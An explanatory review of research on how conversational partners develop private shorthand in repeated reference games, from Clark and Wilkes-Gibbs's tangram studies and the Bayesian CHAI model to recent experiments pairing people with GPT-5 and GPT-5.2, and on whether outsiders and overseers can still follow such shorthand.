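# Shared shorthand between people and AI systems: how it forms in long collaborations and whether outsiders can still read it

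## What is a convention, and why do partners who work together stop explaining?

People who repeatedly do the same work together stop explaining themselves to each other. Instead, they use names, abbreviations and signals they understand from what they have already done together. Psychologists have studied this habit in pairs of people since the 1960s. It now matters in practice because people work for long stretches with language models, robots and other AI systems, and somebody else often has to check the result.

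*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) reproduces a typical laboratory exchange. Two students sat on either side of a screen with identical sets of twelve abstract black figures, and one had to tell the other which figure came next. The first student said that the figure resembled someone trying to climb stairs, with one foot way above the other. The second asked whether it had a slanted diamond on the right side, and it did. The pair used 54 words and six turns on that figure. Two rounds later, "the person climbing the stairs" was enough, and the exchange took 11 words. By the sixth round, the first student said only "stair climber" and the second said okay.

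### Convention, common ground and shorthand

Many other names would have worked as well as "stair climber", including one that mentioned the diamond, provided both partners used the same one. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, in which the parties want their choices to match and could match in more than one way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example from Thomas Schelling's 1960 work, in which two people each name heads or tails and both win a prize if they name the same side. Schelling's answer was that they need a signal that each recognises and knows the other recognises.

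The philosopher David Lewis drew on such games in his 1969 book *Convention*. His account is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Lewis considered a population whose members keep meeting the same kind of situation, and a regularity R in how they act in it. In the strict version of his definition, R is a convention when the following things are true and are common knowledge in the population:

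- everyone conforms to R;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform to R;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone wants any one person to conform, given that all the others do;
- everyone would have wanted the same for some rival regularity R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, had the others been following R′.

The last condition makes a convention arbitrary, meaning it could have been otherwise. People everywhere eat, sleep and breathe, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and these are not conventions. Greetings are conventions, since some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek. The name "stair climber" also fits the definition, with a population of two. R is the practice of using that name for that figure, R′ is the practice of using any other name, and each student expects the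 other to follow R because it worked last time.

That expectation depends on common ground, which is what partners know and know that they share. In *Grounding in communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) hold that every collective action rests on common ground and that partners have to update it moment by moment. Shorthand relies on common ground more than any other kind of convention does. It is a word, phrase, code or signal that is shorter than the explanation it replaces and that the partners understand through their shared history.

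Some conventions belong to a whole community. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, in *From Partners to Populations*, give the example of a customer who can order an espresso at any café in the United States and expect roughly the same drink. "Stair climber" has its meaning only between the two people who used it. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark introduced the term "conceptual pact" for such local agreements in 1996, and *When conceptual pacts are broken* describes them as temporary and flexible agreements to view an object in a particular way. Researchers disagree about whether a pact counts as a convention. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, reserve "convention" for word meanings that a language community knows independently of any one dialogue. *From Partners to Populations* uses "ad hoc convention" and "conceptual pact" interchangeably.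 Lewis's conditions favour the wider usage, because they don't require a large population. In practice, an outsider can look up "espresso" in a dictionary but would have to ask one of the two partners what "stair climber" meant.

### The repeated reference game

Most of the evidence comes from one experimental design, the repeated reference game. One partner, the director, knows which picture is the target and describes it so that the other, the matcher, can pick it out of a set. The same pictures come back round after round, so the experimenter can track how each description changes. Experimenters usually choose pictures with no obvious name, because partners would call a picture of a zebra "the zebra" from the start.

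Krauss and Weinheimer reported in 1964 that people shorten a description as they reuse it with a partner. In their best-known example, a description beginning "the one that looks like an upside-down martini glass" shrank to "martini". Speakers shortened their phrases only if the listener could talk back, and in a 1966 follow-up, people who spoke into a tape recorder shortened theirs less. Speakers therefore cut an explanation when they have reason to think the listener has understood it, not merely because they have repeated it.

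Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, turned this into the version that later researchers copied. Eight pairs of Stanford students arranged twelve tangrams, figures built from the seven pieces of a Chinese puzzle, over six rounds lasting about 25 minutes. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one, and the pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures. One director started with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended with "the ice skater". The director had also switched from "a person who", which introduces something new, to "the ice skater", which presupposes that the matcher already knows which figure is meant.

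Part of this shortening occurs because fewer figures remain on the table as a round goes on, and the last one hardly needs describing. If this were the only cause, descriptions would shorten by the same amount within every round. Instead, they shortened by 4.6 words for each successive position in the first round, 1.0 in the second and 0.4 in the sixth. By then the pairs had names that worked however many figures were left.

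Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argued that partners minimise the work they do together, from the first attempt at a description until both accept that the matcher has understood, whereas older theories assumed that a speaker looks alone for the shortest phrase that singles out the object. A director who is short of time, or unsure what the matcher will make of a shape, does better to offer a rough description, which the matcher can question or replace, than to search for a perfect one. Once both have accepted a description, they can reuse it with almost no effort, and repeating the full explanation would waste time. They aim for understanding that is good enough for the purpose at hand, which leaves room for error. A listener may let a doubtful phrase pass, or even feign understanding, to avoid another round of questions.

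Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, repeated the experiment online with typed messages and analysed 83 pairs rather than eight. Each pair saw the twelve tangrams six times, and descriptions again became shorter. Three quarters of matchers sent at least one message during the first round, often a question, but only 4% did so in the last. Directors shortened a description less when the matcher had picked the wrong figure the time before. Accuracy did not fall as descriptions got shorter. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026), which draws on the same corpus, cites a first-round accuracy of 78%, and most pairs were close to perfect by the end. The final accuracy is slightly inflated because the experimenters had removed eight pairs who seemed to be guessing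 or rushing.

The larger corpus also let Hawkins and colleagues test Lewis's idea that a convention is arbitrary but stable. They converted each description into a list of numbers, using a method that gives words with similar meanings similar numbers, and compared the lists. From round to round, each pair's description of a figure changed less, while different pairs' descriptions of it grew further apart. Several pairs ended up calling one figure "ghost", others chose "angel" or "flying", and many more had names of their own. The pairs' descriptions had overlapped at the start, so the differences came largely from the collaboration.

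The names were still partly predictable from the first descriptions. Of the words in the final descriptions, 57% had already appeared in the first one, and a word the director had initially used for only one figure was more likely to survive than a word used for several. People also tended to drop whole phrases at once, and nouns outlasted pronouns and articles. The tangrams may have encouraged people to keep nouns, since each figure is a separate object to name. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that people describing events, or objects that vary along a scale, might develop a more systematic code. Their online sessions were also too short to show what happens over longer periods.

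### Short phrases, borrowed words and silent signals

Partners in the experiments used three forms of shorthand, some harder for outsiders to understand than others. The easiest is shortened language, in which partners drop part of a description but the remaining words keep their usual meaning. A stranger who had the cards would have a fair chance of finding "the ice skater".

Ordinary words given a new meaning are harder for outsiders to understand than clipped phrases. One director in the 1986 experiment shortened "the guy in a sleeping bag" to "sleeping bag", which then meant the man inside it. A reader can usually tell when a clipped phrase is missing something, but has no such clue with "sleeping bag", because it already has a familiar meaning. Another pair never agreed on what a figure looked like and used "your monk" and "my machine-gun" for the same card.

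Actions can also carry a message. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's account, a matcher who lets the director go on to the next figure accepts the last description. Nobody has to say so, because both expect an objection if something is wrong. Playing a particular card or handing over a particular tool could work the same way if the partners expect it to. An outsider may see the action and never suspect that it was a message. The signal can also be false, because the matcher may have misunderstood without noticing or may be pretending to understand.

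### What happens when the partner changes

If "stair climber" were simply a good name for the figure, a director would keep using it with anyone. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark tested this by giving each director a second matcher after six rounds with the first. They varied where the second matcher had been during those six rounds, with eight groups of three students in each condition.

| Where the second matcher had been | Words per figure, last round with first matcher | Words per figure, first round with second matcher | Share of figures introduced with "the …" or a bare name in that round |
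|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the director, silent but included | 8.8 | 15.4 | 86% |
| In another room, following the talk and the director's figures by video | 11.3 | 22.6 | 50% |
| In the same room, hearing the talk but unable to see the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 | 18% |
| In another room, doing something unrelated | 8.2 | 30.4 | 10% |

When paired with a complete newcomer, directors went from about 8 words per figure back up to 30. They had needed 41 with their first partner, so practice helped somewhat, but most of the saving was lost when the partner changed. Directors started with descriptions again and let new names develop. No director in the transcripts handed over the old vocabulary by announcing that a figure would be called "stair climber" from now on.

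The two middle rows are more surprising. Directors explained more to students who had followed everything by video than to those who had sat at the table, even though the directors knew that both groups had learned the same amount. With groups this small, the difference in word counts is borderline, but the differences in time and in the use of "the" are clearer. Students who had heard every word without seeing the figures fared no better than newcomers, because the directors were unwilling to rely on anything those students had heard.

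Names can spread beyond a pair over time. *From Partners to Populations* describes an experiment by Fay and colleagues (2010) in which members of eight-person groups took turns communicating in pairs through drawings. After several changes of partner, people started new pairings with the drawings they had settled on earlier, as if these now belonged to the group. The experiment had only four groups, so the speed of that change is uncertain.

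### Partners, outsiders and overseers

The students who formed a name together were partners. An outsider is anyone who took no part in forming it, such as a bystander or a colleague who joins later. An overseer is an outsider who has to judge or correct what the partners are doing. The classic experiments had no overseer, so nobody had to decide from the words "stair climber" whether the matcher had picked up the right card.

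Someone who reviews a chat log without seeing the partners' files or screen is in much the same position as the students who could hear but not see. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark measured how much directors chose to explain, not how much listeners understood. In other experiments that tested listeners directly, people who missed the start of a conversation often could not follow the short forms used at its end.

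Partners have little reason to notice when outsiders struggle to follow their shorthand, because the shorter description saves them effort and works as well for them as the long one did. They don't have to consider an overseer's effort unless someone makes it part of the task. The shorthand may therefore make their work harder for an outsider to understand. It is an open question how much understanding outsiders lose when one of the partners is a machine, and whether a team can keep saving effort without that loss.

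## How does an explanation turn into shorthand, step by step?

The partner might not have understood "stair climber" in the first round, but by the sixth it was safe to use. In *From Partners to Populations*, Hawkins and colleagues explain the difference as learning about a partner. Nobody knows exactly what a word will mean to someone else, so people start with a guess, revise it after every exchange, and choose their words by weighing the chance of being understood against the effort of producing them. Their model, CHAI (Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference), is Bayesian, which means that it represents beliefs as probabilities and that each observation raises the probability of the beliefs under which that observation was likely.

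### The speaker, the listener and the update

The model starts from a lexicon, a list of which words apply to which objects, with φ standing for one possible lexicon. A speaker doesn't know which lexicon a partner uses, and so spreads probability over many of them, written P(φ). In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a doctor should allow that "sclerotic aorta" may have no clear meaning for a new patient, but be nearly sure that the patient understands "dog".

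The calculation begins with an imagined listener who takes words literally:

L₀(o | u, φ) ∝ 1 if message u applies to object o in lexicon φ, and 0 if it does not

The left side is the probability that this listener picks object o after hearing message u. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values must be scaled to add up to 1 across the objects. If "skater" applies to only one of twelve figures, the literal listener always picks that one. If it applies to three, the listener picks each with probability one third.

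The next formula gives the value of a message to the speaker, or its utility:

U(u; o, φ) = (1 − w) · ln L₀(o | u, φ) − w · c(u)

Here o is the object the speaker has in mind, and c(u) is the effort the message takes, which rises with its length. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much effort matters compared with success. The natural logarithm, ln, of the chance of success is 0 when success is certain and −0.69 when the chance is one half. It falls without limit as the chance approaches zero, so a message that misleads the listener is far worse than one that leaves the listener guessing.

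Since the speaker doesn't know which lexicon the partner has, the speaker averages over all of them:

S(u | o) ∝ exp{α · Σ P(φ) · U(u; o, φ)}

S(u | o) is the probability that the speaker chooses message u for object o, exp is the exponential function, and Σ sums over every possible lexicon. α sets how reliably the speaker chooses the best message. At 0, every message is equally likely, and at high values the speaker nearly always chooses the best one.

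The listener works backwards from the message:

L(o | u) ∝ exp{α · Σ P(φ) · ln S₁(u | o, φ)}

L(o | u) is the probability that the listener picks o on hearing u, and α and P(φ) are now the listener's. S₁(u | o, φ) is the probability that a speaker who assumed φ would choose u to refer to o. The listener tends to pick the object that best explains why the speaker used those words.

After each exchange both partners revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule:

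P(φₖ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) · P(φₖ)

Here φₖ is partner k's lexicon, and Dₖ is the record of exchanges with that partner: what the speaker meant, what the speaker said and which object the listener picked. P(φₖ) is the belief about the lexicon before the exchanges, P(Dₖ | φₖ) is how likely the record would be if the partner had that lexicon, and the left side is the revised belief. The speaker learns from the listener's choice, and the listener from the speaker's words. Older exchanges count for less. In the simulations, an exchange's weight is multiplied by 0.8 for each trial further back, so one from five trials ago has about a third of the weight of the latest.

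All this learning depends on feedback. After every trial in the model, both partners see what the speaker meant and what the listener picked. Outside the laboratory, as Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge, people sometimes discover a misunderstanding only much later, after it has had consequences. Partners who cannot check each other's understanding can only rely on the expectations they came with.

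### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and come from no experiment. A director wants the matcher to pick a tangram that resembles an ice skater. The director can say "a skater leaning forward with one leg raised", which is eight words, or just "skater". Each word costs 0.05:

utility = ln(probability of being understood) − 0.05 × number of words

This is the model's formula with w at about 0.048, divided by 1 − w, which leaves the ranking of messages unchanged.

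The long description has a 0.9 chance of success, so its utility is ln 0.9 − 0.40 = −0.51. To the matcher, "skater" is equally likely to mean this figure or another one, so the single word has a 0.5 chance of success and a utility of ln 0.5 − 0.05 = −0.74. The director gives the long description because its utility is higher.

The matcher picks the right figure, and both see that it was right. The long description included the word "skater", so the matcher now has evidence about that word too. Suppose the director's use of it had a probability of 0.8 if "skater" means this figure and 0.2 if it means the other. The probability of the right meaning becomes

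(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and after a second success

(0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94.

For simplicity the director has the same estimate as the matcher, whereas in the full model each partner has a separate one.

| Successful uses so far | Chance that the matcher understands "skater" | Utility of "skater" | Utility of the eight-word description | Chance that an outsider understands "skater" |
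|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.74 | −0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.27 | −0.51 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.94 | −0.11 | −0.51 | 0.50 |

The director favors the short form once its chance of success passes about 0.63, which takes only one success. That would be true even if the long description had meanwhile become certain to work, because its eight words would still carry a penalty of 0.40. With α at 8, the director would choose the long description 87% of the time at the start and "skater" 87% of the time one round later.

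At that point the director accepts a 0.8 chance of success instead of 0.9 to save seven words. How soon this happens depends on the penalty per word. With a penalty of 0.01, the long description would still be better after one success, and the director would wait for a second success before shortening it.

An outsider who missed the exchange stays at 0.5. In the first round, the outsider would have had the same 0.9 chance as the matcher of following the director. One round later, the matcher's chance is 0.8 and the outsider's is 0.5. The director's calculation doesn't include the outsider's chance of understanding, so this loss doesn't affect the choice of words.

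Hawkins and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 simulated pairs. The speakers had four words and could combine two of them. Two of the words each had a 55% chance of meaning the object in question. Either word alone would mislead the listener in 45% of the possible lexicons, but both together would do so in only about 20%. In about half of the lexicons, the two words contradicted each other, so the listener learned nothing but wasn't misled. Using both words was therefore worth the extra effort at first. Messages shortened from an average of about 1.5 words in the first round to about one by the end.

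People also seem to hedge when they are unsure of a partner. In their 1996 study, Brennan and Clark found more expressions such as "sort of" in early trials than in later ones. John Carroll reexamined Krauss and Weinheimer's 1964 transcripts and found that in three quarters of them, the eventual name, like "skater" here, was already prominent in the early descriptions, often as the main noun.

Shorthand does not always make messages shorter. Hawkins and colleagues point out that people who can choose their topic may use the saved effort to say more in the same number of words. A settled name can also be used to build further names, and an outsider would then have to work out what the first name means before understanding the second.

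### Why pairs diverge and early accidents persist

Two pairs of partners can start with identical beliefs and still settle on different names for the same things. Hawkins and colleagues showed this in a simulation with a circle, a square and two equally short words that had no meaning at the start. The first speaker has no reason to prefer either word for the circle, so picks one at random, and the listener guesses which shape it means. If the guess is right, both have evidence that this word means the circle and that the other means the square, since a cooperative speaker with a better word for the circle would have used it. Both act on this in the next round, which produces more evidence for the same meanings. A pair that happens to start with the other word ends up with the meanings reversed.

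A wrong guess gives the partners conflicting evidence about what the word means. The listener finds out which object the speaker meant and connects the word with it. The speaker sees which object the listener picked and concludes that the word means that object to the listener. Whether they resolve the conflict depends on what they happen to do next. It helps that older exchanges fade, because an early misunderstanding would otherwise keep interfering.

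Each time a name works, the speaker has more reason to repeat it. Suppose "dancer" would have suited the figure in the worked example just as well as "skater". After two successes, "skater" has a 0.94 chance of working, while "dancer" still has a chance of about 0.5, only because the director never tried it.

People can keep using a name after the reason for it has gone. Brennan and Clark had speakers refer to a shoe among unrelated objects, where "the shoe" was enough. The speakers then referred to it among other shoes, where they needed a more specific name like "the pennyloafer". When the shoe was again among unrelated objects, many speakers still said "pennyloafer". But Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016) argued in *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts* that an agreement about how to see an object is tied to its context, and that partners switch to new expressions when the context requires a different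 view.

Pairs also develop different names partly because their tasks require different distinctions. Hawkins and colleagues gave 127 pairs a set of 16 made-up words and eight objects that differed in shape, colour or texture, and shade. Some pairs always had to tell the target from a very similar object, such as a lighter square from a darker one of the same colour. They used an average of 8.3 different words per round, and their most common final system had one word for each object. Pairs who never had to make such fine distinctions used an average of 5.5, and most often settled on four general words that covered two objects each. An outsider who knows what the partners had to distinguish could therefore guess how specific their words are, but not what each word means.

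### From a private name to a community's name

So far the model explains names that belong to one pair. To explain how some of them spread, Hawkins and colleagues add a second level of belief:

P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) · P(φₖ | Θ) · P(Θ)

The new symbol, Θ, stands for how lexicons are distributed in the community: which meanings most people share and how much people vary. P(Θ) is the speaker's belief about this distribution, and P(φₖ | Θ) is what the speaker expects from partner k, given Θ, before they have talked.

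Success with one partner is weak evidence about Θ, because the name may be peculiar to that partner. So the speaker goes back to long descriptions with the next partner, as directors did in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment. If the second and third partners also use the name, it is more likely that people in this group generally do. In the worked example, the speaker will open with "skater" to a stranger once the expectation from Θ alone passes about 0.63.

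Hawkins and colleagues compared this with two simpler models. In one, speakers use a single lexicon for everyone, so they never return to longer descriptions when the partner changes. In the other, they keep a separate lexicon for each partner, so they start from nothing with each new one. The researchers then put 92 people into 23 groups of four. Each person played with the other three in turn, describing the same four tangrams over four rounds with each partner.

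Descriptions became shorter while people kept the same partner and longer again when the partner changed, but the first description for each new partner was shorter than the first one for the previous partner. Only the two-level model predicted all three patterns. Practice at describing tangrams could also have shortened these first descriptions, but people's word choices are better evidence against that explanation. People in the same group who were not currently playing together came to use more of the same words, while different groups settled on different words.

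### Do names extend to new objects?

Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, tested whether a name is only a label for one object, as a person's name is, or expresses a way of seeing that also applies to other things. They recruited 163 pairs and analysed the 151 that finished properly. Each person first described 20 tangrams alone. The partners then played a reference game with ten other tangrams, five of which appeared in all five rounds and five only once. Finally, they described the original 20 to each other without feedback. The figures came in sets of three that looked alike, with one from each set in the game and two among the original 20.

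After the game, partners described the undiscussed figures slightly more similarly than before, with a rise of about 0.03 on a scale where identical descriptions score 1. Practice may explain some of this, because people who have just played the same game may settle into a similar style of describing. Comparing the sets of figures is a better test, since only some sets contained a figure that the partners had discussed repeatedly. Similarity seemed to rise more for those sets, but the estimated difference was only 0.01 and its credible interval reached zero. However, a Bayes factor of 15.5 favoured a real difference.

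People also reused more of their earlier wording when a new figure looked more like the old one. This fits the idea of a shared way of seeing, but one set in each game was the same figure three times, so reusing a name there did not extend it to anything new. Ji and colleagues have good evidence that partners' descriptions converge even for objects they have not discussed, but weaker evidence that repeating a name causes this. If it does, a glossary of a pair's names would not cover everything the partners can understand, because they could apply a name to something new without discussing it.

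### Could priming and simple reuse be enough?

The partners in CHAI reason a great deal about each other. Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, argued that people manage most conversations without such reasoning. They explained this by priming, in which hearing a phrase automatically and effortlessly activates it in memory and makes the hearer more likely to use it next. Priming affects sounds, words, grammar and the partners' overall picture of the situation, and matching at one level encourages matching at the others. Partners end up with what Pickering and Garrod call an implicit common ground. They build it by processing the same phrases, without either working out what the other knows.

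Partners can usually repair a misunderstanding in the same way. Pickering and Garrod describe two players in a maze game who both said "two along", one counting boxes and the other counting the links between them. Each rephrased whatever didn't fit their own picture until the mismatch disappeared. In their reply to critics, Pickering and Garrod still argued that modelling the other person plays a minimal role.

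There is good evidence that people often fail to consider what a partner knows. In a 1996 experiment by Horton and Keysar, speakers under time pressure didn't consider what the listener could see. In later work by Keysar and colleagues, listeners at first considered objects they knew the speaker couldn't see.

Barr (2004) showed in *Establishing conventional communication systems* that simulated agents can also form shared conventions without any model of their partners. Each agent had four signals for four meanings and learned only whether an exchange had succeeded. In one version, agents kept a signal that worked and often swapped one that failed. Groups of 100 agreed on a common system, and they did so fastest when each agent remembered only the two exchanges before the current one. This challenges Lewis's requirement of common knowledge, at least for agents this simple. However, all the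 signals were the same length, so the simulations could not show why a description gets shorter.

Hawkins and colleagues make the same objection to priming. A matcher who has just heard a long description should be primed to repeat the long description. Besides the slower shortening after a matcher's mistake, they cite several findings that priming and simple reuse have trouble explaining:

- Speakers shorten their descriptions even when the listener is silent and they learn only that the choice was right. They then hear no phrases from the listener that could prime them.
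- In a 1992 study by Hupet and Chantraine, people described the same pictures repeatedly for an imaginary partner who would see the descriptions later. Their descriptions did not get shorter, and some got longer.
- Speakers return to longer descriptions when the partner changes, although the short name is as fresh in their memory as before.

Brennan and Metzing (2004) argued in *Two steps forward, one step back* that Pickering and Garrod had ignored how people adapt to particular partners. One possible reply is that a partner's face or voice might serve as a memory cue that brings back the words used with that person, whereas a stranger's would bring back nothing. Hawkins and colleagues accept that the brain could use this kind of memory process to carry out the inference in their model. Their formulas describe what partners learn from each exchange, and priming may be part of how partners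 learn it.

The evidence on listeners gives more support to the simpler account. *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension* (Kronmüller and Barr, 2015) combined ten experiments on how listeners respond when a speaker keeps or drops an established name. There were three separate effects with different time courses, and common ground accounted for only a minor part of the total. A reasonable reading is that feedback and knowledge of the partner determine when speakers are willing to shorten a name, while ordinary memory explains much of how people recall and recognise it.

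A speaker who keeps track of what each listener knows can switch back to full explanations when a newcomer joins. But a speaker who uses the familiar phrase simply because it comes to mind first may not notice that the newcomer is lost. Horton and Keysar's speakers took account of what the listener knew more often when they had time, and used whatever came to mind first more often when they were hurried.

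## Do people and language models form shorthand with each other?

Language models form little shorthand with people unless someone has trained them to. They have the record they would need, because each request to a model can include everything the partners have written so far. But writing an extra sentence takes them no effort, so they have no reason to be brief unless their training or instructions penalize length.

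Early tests suggested that models could understand shorthand better than they could produce it. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested five models that accept images as well as text in a game where a director describes one of four similar photographs and a matcher picks it out. When GPT-4 was the matcher and received descriptions from recorded human games, its accuracy rose over the rounds much as a person's does. As directors, none of the five became more efficient on their own, and GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on. When told to write less, these three shortened their messages but kept introducing new words, which the matcher had to interpret. They settled on stable short names only when they were also told to reuse words from earlier descriptions.

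*TRACE* (2026) cites a similar result from Zhao and Conwell, who tested five later models on tangrams in 2025. Pairs of models formed no conventions comparable to those of human pairs.

### People and GPT-5 in the tangram game

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of students, pairs of copies of OpenAI's GPT-5, and mixed pairs. The students did not know whether their partner was a person or a model. Each pair played 50 rounds with the same ten tangrams, so every figure came up five times. In each round, the director sent one description, the matcher picked a figure without replying, and both then saw the right answer. The partners alternated between the two roles. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the students, plus directions for formatting its answers. It ran at a low reasoning setting, which limits how much it reasons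 before answering.

| Pair | Accuracy, first ten rounds | Accuracy, last ten rounds | Words per description, first ten rounds | Words per description, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between 20 and 58 | about 30 |

Only the human pairs developed much shorthand. The copies of GPT-5 clearly learned from their shared history, since their accuracy jumped to 86% the second time they saw the figures, but the conventions they formed were as long as their original explanations. The mixed pairs became slightly more accurate and slightly briefer. By the end, their descriptions were still about five times as long as those of the human pairs, and the matcher picked the wrong figure in three rounds out of ten.

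People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. In the human pairs, 68% of descriptions compared the figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater. Only 5% did so in the GPT-5 pairs, where most descriptions either listed shapes such as triangles and squares or combined shapes with comparisons. Students also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other. Directors usually kept more of a description that had worked than of one that had failed. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in people and in GPT-5 when it directed another copy of itself, but could not detect it when GPT-5 directed a person.

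In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove the differences in style by using a new "humanlike" prompt to instruct GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They recruited 32 human pairs, 39 mixed pairs with this prompt and 39 with the original one. The new prompt made the mixed pairs' messages about as short as those of the human pairs. It also improved accuracy slightly, but accuracy and the reuse of words remained well below the human level. Two copies of GPT-5 playing together with the humanlike prompt were brief, consistent and very accurate. They shortened one description from "leaping dancer" and a list of body parts to just "leaping dancer".

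Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need similar ways of interpreting what they see before they can build conventions. Two copies of a model share the same training and prompt, so a name that one produces is likely to make sense to the other. This reading is plausible, but the second experiment favoured the copies. The researchers had adjusted the prompt in games between copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions looked human, without checking at that stage whether people could follow them. A prompt developed with human matchers might have narrowed the gap.

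The students also had trouble recognising the problem. Of those who played with the humanlike version, 59% thought their partner was a person, compared with 12% of those who played with the original version.

### How to measure whether partners reuse words

Short messages are not enough to show that partners have a shared name, because a director could use a different short phrase every time. Researchers therefore also measure lexical overlap, the share of words in a description that were already in the previous round's description of the same thing. Zeng and colleagues calculate it as

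lexical overlap = |A ∩ B| ÷ |B|

A is the set of content words (which exclude words like "the") in the previous description, and B is the set in the current one. |A ∩ B| is the number of words they share, and |B| is the number of content words in the current description. Jones and colleagues used a variant called Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared words by |A ∪ B|, the number of distinct content words in the two descriptions combined.

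Hua and Artzi introduced a measure of new words instead:

word novelty rate = (words added + words replaced) ÷ |A|

Dropped words do not count, since people normally drop words when they form shorthand. Suppose that the previous description was "ice skater, left leg raised", which has five content words. The measures would then give these scores:

| Current description | Lexical overlap | Jaccard similarity | Word novelty rate |
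|---|---|---|---|
| "ice skater, left leg raised" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "ice skater" | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| "ballet dancer" | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

A shortened name and a full repetition get the same scores for lexical overlap and word novelty rate, so these measures need to be read together with length. Jaccard similarity is lower when partners shorten. This may partly explain why the human pairs in Jones and colleagues' first experiment reached only 0.43, while the copies of GPT-5, which barely shortened anything, scored about twice as high. The mixed pairs scored 0.30. In practice, the choice of measure may make little difference, because overlap and Jaccard similarity were strongly correlated in Zeng and colleagues' data.

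Two speakers' wording can also overlap heavily when they have no shared history. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies with 42 human pairs from an existing collection of tangram games. They also created artificial pairs by combining rounds from two different games in which the speakers described the same figure at a similar stage. Both speakers had described the figure before, but never to each other. Roughly one turn in five contained shared wording in real human pairs, but this was rare in artificial human pairs. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs.

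GPT-5 averaged about 59 words per turn, compared with 7 for people, so some overlap was almost inevitable. Wang and colleagues also had to stop a game whenever GPT-5 gave away the target's label, so each figure came up only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 in the human games. GPT-5 therefore had less chance to develop names. Still, their comparison shows that overlap is weak evidence of a convention between two copies of a model. The rise in accuracy from 56% to 99% in Jones and colleagues' experiment is better evidence, because GPT-5's general way of describing tangrams was not enough to succeed in the first rounds.

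### Free conversation about baskets

The matchers in the tangram game couldn't ask what a description meant. Zeng and colleagues let the partners type to each other freely, as in the classic experiments with people. The director saw photographs of 12 baskets and described them in order, and the matcher had to find them among 18 candidates. The partners kept the same roles for four rounds. The 89 pairs were 32 human pairs, 18 pairs of GPT-5.2 copies, 22 pairs in which a person directed GPT-5.2, and 17 in which GPT-5.2 directed a person. The researchers turned off the model's reasoning to keep its replies quick.

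Human pairs improved from 80% accuracy to over 90% while using fewer words. Pairs in which a person directed GPT-5.2 had the lowest accuracy in the first round and did not improve. They also needed the most words and turns. One director called a basket "the front facing rabbit with feet", taking the word "feet" from GPT-5.2's earlier questions. When GPT-5.2 confirmed the description, it mentioned the red eyes again, though the director had just left them out.

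When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85%, slightly above the human pairs, and then fell by an average of 15 percentage points per round, which implies about 40% in the last round. The model's descriptions also became less consistent. Their lexical overlap in the second round was about the same as in human pairs, but in the next two rounds GPT-5.2 added more and more new words for baskets the partners had already identified.

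Besides using unstable names, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or described the wrong one altogether. In one game, the matcher asked whether the band around a bucket-shaped basket had a zigzag pattern, and placed the basket correctly in the first two rounds. In the third, GPT-5.2 described a basket shaped like a cat's head instead, so the matcher could not have known which basket to place. Zeng and colleagues do not estimate how many errors each problem caused. The fall in accuracy is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.2 was an unreliable director in this setup, but it doesn't show how well people understand a model's shorthand.

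Matchers rated how much the collaboration had improved at 4.9 out of 5 when the director was human and 2.1 when it was GPT-5.2. Some asked questions at first and then seemed to give up.

### Why the experiments disagree about pairs of models

Both teams found that copies of a model do not shorten their descriptions much by themselves. They disagree about accuracy, which rose to 99% in one experiment and fell from 92% to 77% in the other. The experiments differed in many ways:

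| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Ten tangrams | 12 baskets among 18 candidates |
| Times each object came up | Five | Four |
| Conversation | One description, no reply | Free typed conversation |
| Roles | Alternating | Fixed |
| Model | GPT-5, low reasoning | GPT-5.2, no reasoning |
| Images from earlier rounds | Still available to the model | No longer available |

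Baskets may be harder to name than tangrams, which people readily compare to dancers and skaters. Free conversation lets a matcher ask questions, which might explain why the basket pairs started so much higher and had less room to improve. Free conversation also produces more text, because GPT-5.2 often repeated whole descriptions to confirm them. Alternating roles gives both partners practice in producing the names as well as understanding them. Neither team tested these differences separately.

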